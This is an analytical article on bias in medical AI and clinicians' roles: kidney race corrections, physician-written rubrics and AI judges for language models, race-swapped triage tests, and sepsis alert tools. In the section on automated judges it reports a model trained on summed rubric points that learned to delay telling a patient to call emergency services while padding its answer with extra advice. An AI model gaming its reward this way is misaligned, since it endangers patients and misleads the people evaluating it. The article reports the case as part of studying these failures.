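The year and image size matter because they can reveal which clinic or camera a photograph came from. If one clinic mostly treats cancer, a model can learn to recognise its equipment. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of rulers, which often appear in photographs from cancer clinics because staff use them to track tumours. A model that relies on the ruler may fail on a phone photograph taken at home. The article also describes a model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

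The zero for skin colour means that skin colour alone gave no information about whether a lesion was malignant. A model trained on these images could still be less accurate for some people. Models can do badly on dark skin because they have seen few examples of it, as in the Stanford dermatology study. G-AUDIT searches for shortcuts, which are only one cause of unequal performance.

Its results can be hard to interpret even when they identify a possible shortcut. In a dataset about stigmatising language in medical notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of the three tasks. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

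In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive care records, missing values made up a large share of the most detectable potential shortcuts. One was a missing temperature reading. As with a missing test result, a clinician from the unit may know why it is missing, which affects what the team should do. Filling in a typical temperature would be reasonable if the reading was lost at random, but not if the sickest patients were the ones without readings.

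Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the field still have to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a useful medical sign. They also write that their method would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically. It could do so only if the dataset recorded which patients had a drain, and the dataset in the chest-drain study did not. Someone first had to suspect drains and arrange for them to be labelled. G-AUDIT is better than a clinician at checking a long list of attributes across every patient, but a clinician may think of one that nobody recorded. Duke's testing delay would have been hard for either to find, because it distorted the label itself.

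### The race correction in kidney function

Clinicians choose inputs for simple formulas as well as AI models. Some of these formulas include a race correction, which changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The best-known of these formulas estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

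Andrew Levey, a kidney specialist, and his colleagues introduced a widely used version of the correction in 1999. They developed an equation from data on 1,628 patients in a US study of kidney disease. Black participants had a higher measured GFR, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 18%. The researchers suggested that Black people had more muscle on average and therefore produced more creatinine. Later critics considered this explanation poorly supported.

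An updated equation from 2009 reduced the correction to 15.9%. For a man whose creatinine level *C* is above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

eGFR = 141 × (*C*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

In the United States, patients not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated GFR is 20 or lower. Two 55-year-old men, one Black and one white, might both have a creatinine level of 3.6.

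| Equation | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| 2021, without race | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 equation, the white patient could start building up waiting time but the Black patient could not, even though their blood results were identical. A white man of this age would qualify at a creatinine level of about 3.3, and a Black man at about 3.7.

After campaigns by medical students and doctors, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to review the correction. In September 2021, it recommended that all US laboratories switch to a new equation without race. For the same kind of patient, the new equation is

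eGFR = 142 × (*C*/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

Levey was on the team that developed it, so clinicians and researchers in the same field both introduced the correction and, more than 20 years later, removed it. Clinical expertise was present throughout, and the main change was in which questions the profession was willing to ask about race.

Removing race had mixed effects on the accuracy of the estimates. In 2021, Lesley Inker, Levey and colleagues compared the equations with directly measured GFR and reported the typical error for each group.

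| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the error stayed about the same size but changed direction. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5, so the new equation looks less fair by calibration alone. Its defenders can reply that overestimating kidney function in Black patients delayed specialist care and transplants, and that these delays are more harmful than early referral. But a low estimate can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or rule it out. Adding cystatin C, another blood marker, avoids much of this trade-off. Equations that included it were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups, and the task force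 recommended using it more widely.

The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had received extra waiting time, averaging two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

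This is unusually direct evidence that changing an input can alter patients' care. It doesn't show how many people lived longer, because some of those 2,800 would have received a kidney anyway. Changing the equation also didn't make up for past delays, which took a separate order to correct waiting times. Kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients up the list moves others down, which raises questions about organ allocation that no equation can settle.

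### Who was in the original studies

Few clinical formulas include race, but many come from studies of unrepresentative patient groups. In 2025, Obra, Singh and colleagues reviewed 690 clinical decision instruments, which are scores and rules that help clinicians decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Only about 2% of the instruments used race or ethnicity as an input. Across the studies behind the instruments, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male.

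These figures show a risk of bias rather than bias itself. A rule developed mostly in White patients may work equally well in others if the disease looks the same and staff record it the same way. A small male majority may also be appropriate for a condition more common in men. But a small group supplies too few cases to check how well the rule works in that group. If 10% of patients have the disease, 60 minority patients in a study of 1,000 would include only about six cases.

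The great majority of instruments contain no race term, so deleting race terms can't fix this problem for them. Clinicians developed many of these instruments, so their involvement evidently did not guarantee a representative sample. Developers would need to recruit different patients or test each instrument in the groups that the original study left out.

### When a race term corrects for worse data

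Removing race can also make a model worse for Black patients. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson gave an example in 2024, predicting who would develop colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, a US study that recruited many Black and low-income participants. Family history is an important input, but it predicted cancer less well in Black participants than in White ones, possibly because Black participants had less complete records of their relatives' illnesses.

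In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people. In each group, 200 people have a family history of cancer and a 10% risk of developing it, while the other 800 have a 2.5% risk. Group A's records are complete, but group B's contain only half of the family histories.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with no recorded family history | 800 | 900 |
| Cancers among them | 20 | 30 |
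| Their actual risk | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Risk predicted without using group | 2.9% | 2.9% |

A model that ignores group gives everyone without a recorded history the same predicted risk of 2.9%. That is too high for group A and too low for group B, where 100 of the 900 people without a recorded history do have one. If the hospital offers early screening at a predicted risk of 3%, none of those 900 people will get it, although their average risk is above 3%. Adding a term for group would correct both predictions.

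Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson found the same pattern in the real data. The cancer model without race underestimated risk in Black participants. Adding race improved its predictions for them and increased their share of the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening. The race term in the kidney equation had the opposite effect, making Black patients look healthier and delaying their care.

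Obermeyer and Pierson had also worked on the knee pain study, in which a better measure of disease reduced a racial gap without using race as an input. A better measure would be preferable here too, because a race term raises the estimated risk for all 900 people in group B but can't identify the 100 whose relatives had cancer. A clinician who knows that the histories are incomplete could arrange for staff to ask patients again, with an interpreter if necessary. Until those answers are in the records, leaving race out could mean offering screening to fewer of the Black patients who need it.

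## Physicians as raters and rubric writers for language models

Physicians shape medical language models by writing example answers for training, comparing the models' answers and setting the criteria for a good one. More than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions in early 2026, according to Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), so bias in the physicians' judgments could affect many patients. These physicians count as embedded clinicians, although some only score answers and have no say in how developers use the scores.

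### How a physician's judgment enters a model

The simplest thing a physician can contribute is an example of a good reply to a patient's question. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to produce similar replies, with similar omissions. If none of the examples explains what to do when a patient can't afford a drug, they won't teach the model to explain it.

Preference ratings take less of a physician's time. The physician reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a common formula for the chance that a physician prefers answer A to answer B is

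P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If 60% of physicians prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Training therefore favours answer A, even if the other 40% of physicians rejected it because it was wrong for Black patients.

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria, such as whether the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, and assigns points to each. Developers use rubrics to test models, and *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes recent work that also uses them as rewards in training.

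Physicians can't score answers as fast as models write them, so developers often have another language model apply the rubric. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) call this second model an AI judge in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. If a team trains on the judge's scores, or keeps whichever version scores highest, the judge shapes the system as well as measuring its performance. The physicians' influence then depends on what they wrote in the rubric and how well the judge applies it.

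### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria and assigned each one points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. Each conversation has about 11 criteria, some specific to it and others from a set of 34 that several physicians had validated. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

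The score for one answer is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a 55-year-old woman tells a language model that her chest has felt tight for 20 minutes. Here is an invented rubric for grading the model's answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks about breathlessness or pain in the arm or jaw | +5 | No | 0 |
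| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| States a definite diagnosis | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The positive points add up to 20 and the answer earns 9, so it scores 45%. Without the definite diagnosis, it would score 75%. The model's overall score is the average across all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

Nobody could tell from this score whether the model would have answered a man with the same symptoms differently.

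### How far the physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians grade answers to see how closely the judge matched them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one answer checked against one of the 34 shared criteria, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. By OpenAI's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1.

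Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30%). Conversations with missing or ambiguous information had about 2.5 times the odds of a split verdict, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than stricter selection of physicians.

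These figures can't reveal a bias that the physicians shared, because a shared bias produces agreement. The same problem arises when developers average clinicians' labels. The public data also identify physicians only by an anonymous code, so it is hard to check whether physicians from different countries or backgrounds graded differently.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why some criteria are worth more than others and no formal link to medical evidence. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Mutisya and colleagues also suggested that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines may increase disagreement. Some later benchmarks address these criticisms. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals linked every criterion that made a medical claim to a source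 and weighted it by clinical importance and the harm an error could do.

Rubric criteria based on guidelines can still favour patients in wealthy countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) used a British reference work as its standard and acknowledges that such advice may differ from local practice. It also doesn't cover all the changes needed in poorer countries, where hospitals may lack the recommended tests and drugs.

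### When a rubric moves to another country

A criterion that is right for a patient in one country can be wrong in another. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. They had to replace foreign ambulance numbers, American blood pressure categories and a recommended blood thinner. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the product name was not enough, because the original criterion would then have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

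An AI model drafted the changes with sources, a specialist selected or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists wrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but they made the final decisions on content and weights.

The researchers then compared the adapted rubrics with plain translations, using 18 models. On the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when grading was repeated. The models ranked much the same under both versions, so the choice of rubric would matter little to a company selecting a model by rank. Training a model with the translated rubrics, however, would sometimes reward advice that is wrong for Japanese patients.

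Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness because its advice reflected one New York hospital. HealthBench drew on physicians from many more places, but its criteria still needed local changes.

### What a good score can hide

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested 22 models and provides the newest published scores. It replaced the original HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, because eight trial models scored too closely together on the original. The table gives results for ten leading models on a scale of 0 to 100.

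| Type of question | Median score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 | 56.3 |

The median score by specialty was highest in obstetrics and gynaecology (60.6) and lowest in psychiatry (49.4). These scores are not broken down by patient group, so a model could answer questions about pregnancy well and still underestimate heart attacks in women. The collaboration also found no suitable benchmark meant mainly for patients and the public. Across all its tests, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country were set in the United States.

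A high score on a physician-written rubric is weak evidence that an answer is free of serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models insert a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for the patient, into otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

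The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric, and the most common result was a tie. With each tie counted as half, the original answer scored higher 59.9% of the time under HealthBench's rubrics, where 50% would be chance. The rate for HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question, was close to chance.

If the answer scored with the invented chest pain rubric also recommended a hundred times the right dose of aspirin, its score would stay at 45%, because no criterion covers that error. Biased advice can go unpenalized in the same way. An answer that recommended the old kidney equation with its race correction would lose no points unless a physician had included a criterion about it.

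Criteria written for a specific question distinguished the two answers better than general ones (61% against 54%). A physician who knows about a particular bias can therefore help by writing a criterion for it. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, includes such criteria for avoiding bias and for considering the social conditions that affect a patient's health. Its creators believe these criteria form the first dedicated equity section in a medical language model benchmark.

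### Automated judges in place of physicians

An AI judge can miss problems even when the rubric covers them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs in which the judges could barely tell a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system, judges limited to pass-or-fail ratings passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

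High agreement with physicians can conceal a judge's failures in one group of patients. If physicians find five unsafe notes among 100 and the judge passes all 100, the two agree on 95 notes. If all five unsafe notes concern patients who need an interpreter, the judge has missed every failure in that group.

Better rubrics can make judges more reliable. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a system that splits its criteria into simple yes-or-no questions. Its agreement with a panel of six experts reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an existing method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing model-written criteria with those of human experts made judges about 27% more accurate on a general-purpose benchmark. Neither result concerns accuracy by patient group.

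A model trained on a judge's scores may also learn to earn points without giving better care. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, the reward was the sum of rubric points. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the points with extra advice. When the researchers tested it against physicians' criteria withheld from training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the untrained model.

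It is also unclear what developers lose when a judge replaces physicians as the source of training labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss several clinical models trained on judges' scores. None of the studies of these models prospectively compared clinicians' labels with a judge's in a way that isolated the effect of the label source and measured the result independently of the judge. ClinAlign came closest, comparing physician-revised rubrics against automatic drafts, but only on benchmarks.

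One proposal is to train two models that differ only in who labelled the cases, then test both on clinical measures set in advance. This would be a good test of whether embedded physicians reduce bias if the researchers also reported errors by patient group. Until someone runs it, a company can't reasonably claim that physicians' labels made its model fairer than a judge's labels would have.

### Who notices bias in an answer

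Clinical training doesn't necessarily prepare someone to recognise a biased answer. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with consumers and health equity experts, who study avoidable differences in health between groups. All three groups rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google.

The raters looked for six kinds of bias. An answer might be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, use stereotypes, ignore social causes of a health gap, accept a biased premise in the question, or risk denying some people information or care. The researchers developed these categories by consulting equity experts, holding focus groups with physicians and running repeated trials. They also created seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers.

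| Question set | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended adversarial queries | 182 | Questions that may contain a biased premise |
| Equity in health AI | 300 | Health disparities, mainly in the United States |
| Red teaming by people | 150 | Questions based on the model's earlier failures |
| Red teaming by a model | 3,558, of which 661 used | Similar questions written by a language model |
| Tropical and infectious diseases | 106 | Diagnosis, treatment and prevention worldwide |
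| Paired questions by people | 123 pairs | Questions that differ in a person's identity or situation |
| Paired questions by a model | 200 pairs | Similar pairs written by a language model |

Consumers rated only the answers to a mixture of 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 of the open-ended adversarial queries. For these answers, physicians reported bias at a rate of 7.8% and equity experts at 22.0%. By majority vote within each group, consumers reported bias more often than either group of experts. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than White consumers.

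The gap between physicians and equity experts was not consistent. Across the seven new sets, physicians reported bias at a rate of 14.1% and equity experts at 12.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians also found more bias than equity experts in the answers to a separate set of everyday health searches. On the human-written pairs, the rates were 12.7% for physicians and 18.3% for equity experts, again with overlapping margins of error. So although physicians missed or dismissed much of what equity experts saw in one set of answers, the study doesn't show that they are generally worse at finding bias.

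A higher rate of reported bias isn't necessarily more accurate, because there was no answer key. Consumers may have noticed real problems that experts overlooked, or they may have marked an answer as biased when they were unsure about the medicine. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations, equity experts for social and historical ones, and consumers for a match with their own experience.

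Nine questions that earlier researchers had used to test for false beliefs about race came closest to having an answer key. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended a kidney calculator with a race correction over the newer ones without it. Recognising that error takes knowledge of both kidney medicine and the history of the correction, so having one physician and one equity expert on a team won't help if neither knows about the correction.

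The amount of bias reported also depends on how a team combines ratings. It rose when one rater's objection was enough and fell when the researchers required a majority. A majority vote would have overruled the two people who spotted the skin myth. Counting every objection would produce more false alarms, but a specialist could check the objections.

Raters using the new rubrics found more bias than those in an earlier evaluation of the same model, who had answered a single question about demographic bias. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier raters were judging many other qualities at the same time. The researchers also did not retrain Med-PaLM 2 on the ratings, so their study can't show whether any group's input would have made the model's answers fairer.

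### Changing only the patient's race

A more direct test for bias changes only the description of the patient. Omar and colleagues used this method in 2025 to test nine models on emergency cases. According to the summary in *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), the models tended to recommend more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients.

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when several copies of a model discuss a case and reach a joint decision. They tested five freely available models on 120 real emergency cases from a US hospital database. Each case had two versions, identical except that one described the patient as Black and the other as White. The models chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

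Before any discussion, changing the patient's race altered between 6.2% and 10.6% of the triage decisions, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model rated the Black version of the patient as more urgent. Llama did this 99 times and the reverse 11 times. MedGemma, the only medical model of the five, was in the middle of the range at 8.1%, so its medical training had not removed the effect.

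The researchers then formed teams of five copies of the same model and tried four ways for the copies to communicate. They tested each of five models three times with each method, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the Black versions received more urgent triage on average than the White versions, and the other three showed no difference. The runs aren't independent, because they all used the same 120 cases, but the direction was very consistent.

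The effect was small. The average gap for each combination ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level, which is like moving two to eight of 120 patients up by one level.

A physician who rated these answers one at a time would have had little chance of noticing a difference by race, because each decision looked reasonable by itself. In an extra experiment, two of the models had to explain their decisions. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race.

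Telling the model to be fair at the final step, or hiding the patient's race at that step, did not close the gap, which changed by no more than about 0.02. By then, race had already influenced the triage levels and test orders that the copies passed on. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Giving the copies different versions of the same patient worked better. When all five could see one another's answers, the gap between the copies that saw a Black patient and those that saw a White patient was 67% to 94% smaller than in an ordinary team. Removing race from the case before any copy saw it was simpler, eliminated the gap by design, and barely affected accuracy. Race is harder to remove from real medical records because other details can reveal it.

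### Does more urgent triage harm Black patients or help them?

Wang and colleagues argue that this bias is harmful even though Black patients would be seen sooner. An emergency department has limited staff, so moving one patient forward makes others wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks and costs, which here would fall on Black patients. The two versions were identical apart from race, so the difference had no basis in the patient's symptoms.

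The best argument on the other side is that health systems have often underestimated Black patients' needs, as the cost algorithm did. If triage notes understate how ill Black patients are, a model that treats these patients as more urgent might be correcting that error. Adding race to the colorectal cancer model had this kind of benefit.

But in that case researchers had measured the error and fitted the race term to it. Nobody fitted the triage shift to a measured error, and its size varied with the model and how the copies communicated. The triage study also included a Black version of every case, whatever the original patient's race. Notes written about a White patient don't need correcting for the undertreatment of Black patients, yet the models applied the same kind of shift to them.

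Accuracy can't settle the matter. The models were about equally accurate for the Black and White versions, but accuracy was measured against the hospital's recorded triage level, which could itself understate Black patients' needs. The models also tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so in four of the five models, rating the Black versions as more urgent brought those ratings slightly closer to the hospital's. This overall tendency is a reason to make the models more cautious with all patients.

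A better test would follow real patients and record who needed emergency surgery or intensive care, or died, within a day or two. If Black patients had these outcomes more often than White patients with the same triage level, some increase in urgency would be justified, and the data would show roughly how much. If the rates were equal, the shift would be an overcorrection. Emergency physicians could help choose the outcomes, because they know which ones depend on how ill a patient is and which depend more on whether a bed was free.

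## What happens when the model reaches patients

A more accurate model improves patients' health only if staff act on its predictions and their actions help. Sepsis tools are a good test of this because hospitals have used them on hundreds of thousands of patients and clinicians helped build several. Sepsis can kill within hours and early antibiotics save lives, so a timely warning could make a large difference. The tools could also narrow a gap in care if they found ill patients whom doctors tend to overlook.

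### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In 2015, frontline clinicians at Duke University Hospital proposed the tool that became Sepsis Watch, and the emergency department began using it in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors and nurses shaped it. Clinicians decided which measurements would count as sepsis and over what period. Clinical leaders prioritized positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, and accepted a model whose reasoning was hard to follow.

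An earlier warning system had worn out frontline staff with alarms, so the clinical team sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse reviews each flagged patient and phones the emergency doctor, who decides on treatment. The team set the threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour, and clinical leaders checked it against 50 cases. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

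Embedded clinicians clearly changed the design, but whether patients benefited is much less clear. Before Sepsis Watch launched, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Duke planned to compare these figures with those after the launch. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists the evaluation as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. Duke does not appear to have published the outcome results.

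Some later accounts give the impression that Sepsis Watch has improved treatment. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) credits it with doing so and reports that 62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours, but that figure comes from the months before the launch.

Sendak and colleagues recognised that a new model can introduce bias that is hard to see in the numbers, and asked two social science institutes to study how the tool affected staff. But the project's weekly reports did not break down any of their eight measures by patients' race or sex.

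### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) marks a patient's electronic record without interrupting the doctor's work. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), the developers used clinicians' feedback to change when the tool raises an alert, making it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably reduced false alarms, but it may also delay some correct alerts. If doctors are slower to order blood tests for some patients, as they were for Hispanic children with sepsis at Duke, the sign will appear later in those patients' records.

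Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study of TREWS in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% in the first group and 17.6% in the second.

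Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* attributes the lower death rate to the algorithm. The study can't show that, because TREWS had flagged everyone in both groups. It compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not.

Those patients may also have differed in other ways. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts for patients who were severely ill or lacked typical symptoms. The researchers could adjust for recorded severity, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. An overstretched ward might also be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS, founded a company that sells such tools, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

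The reduction in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, among patients the system had also flagged as high-risk. The main results do not compare patients by race or sex.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is proprietary, so outsiders know little about what clinicians contributed to it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) cites a test in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alarms were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

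One weakness of the model was that it relied on antibiotic orders, which reflect what doctors already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites research in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when it had only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Using doctors' orders as input can also introduce bias, because patients whose illness doctors are slow to suspect will get lower scores.

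Sepsis Watch also used antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, although clinicians were involved at every stage and might have been expected to object. Sendak and colleagues included these inputs because they had improved performance in earlier work. TREWS did not use antibiotics as an input.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. They did not measure whether patients' outcomes improved.

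| Tool | Study design | Main result | Results by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Before-and-after comparison at one hospital | Apparently unpublished | None |
| TREWS | Flagged patients with and without prompt confirmation | In-hospital mortality 3.3 points lower | Larger reduction in high-risk patients |
| Epic, first version | Pooled accuracy studies | AUROC 0.65 | None in the pooled result |
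| Epic, second version | Accuracy study at four health systems | AUROC 0.82 to 0.92 | AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity |

### The audit by patient group

Of these tools, the second Epic model has the clearest published fairness check, although another is better known for involving clinicians. Wong and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's accuracy in each group was closely related to how common sepsis was in that group. They saw no major departures from this pattern to suggest that the model worked unusually well or badly for any group.

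This is reassuring, but AUROC leaves out some of the errors that matter most. It doesn't show whether a single alarm threshold, which determines who gets a warning, catches the same share of septic patients in every group.

The label is a bigger problem because a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the audit missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Across the four health systems, 4.2% of White patients' visits and 2.1% of Black patients' visits met the definition. Much of that difference could reflect age or the reasons people came to hospital. Some could reflect doctors failing to test and treat Black patients who had sepsis, and the audit cannot separate these explanations.

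The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers its early scores unreliable without one. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If one group waits longer for blood tests, the audit will leave out more of its patients.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the clinicians

Mirugwe argues that clinical co-design "appears to be a major contributing factor" in why TREWS performed better than Epic's first model. He acknowledges that the tools also differed in their training data, labels, settings and institutional support. But he calls the TREWS study a trial, which it was not, and one of the two works he cites for TREWS's development and results is about Sepsis Watch.

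TREWS and the Epic model can't be compared directly, because the evidence for TREWS is about deaths and the evidence for Epic is about accuracy. Even comparing their accuracy would be difficult, because it can vary so much between hospitals. The second Epic model had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. It tended to do worse at specialist centres, where patients are more complicated and more of them develop sepsis after admission. A tool tested only at hospitals with simpler cases would therefore look better, regardless of who built it.

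Epic's model also improved a great deal between versions, but nobody has shown that greater clinician involvement was the cause. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first version's faults included its antibiotic inputs, labels that did not follow a clinical definition, and poor performance outside the hospitals where Epic developed it. Clinicians could have pointed out some of these faults, but a statistician who had read the published criticism could have done so too.

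Hospitals also report fewer deaths after introducing other kinds of sepsis alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. That is close to the relative reduction for TREWS, although the comparisons differ. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients in San Diego before and after the introduction of COMPOSER, which alerts nurses. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17%.

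Most of this evidence is weak. In a review of research up to August 2023, AHRQ, a US government health research agency, identified 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis programmes, none with a separate comparison group. Hospitals that introduce an alert often train staff and start treating sepsis as a priority at the same time, so deaths might have fallen even without the software.

Randomised trials are less common. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies measured effects on care or patients. In one of them, a trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. The trial compared an alert with no alert, so it can't show what effect clinicians' involvement in the design had.

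### A randomised trial of a tool built around nurses' records

CONCERN, an early warning system developed under the nurse scientist Sarah Rossetti, has the strongest recent result for a tool with deep clinical involvement. Nurses who are worried about a patient often check vital signs more frequently than the rules require or add comments to the record. Someone who had never worked on a ward might have treated these extra entries as noise, but CONCERN uses them to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate.

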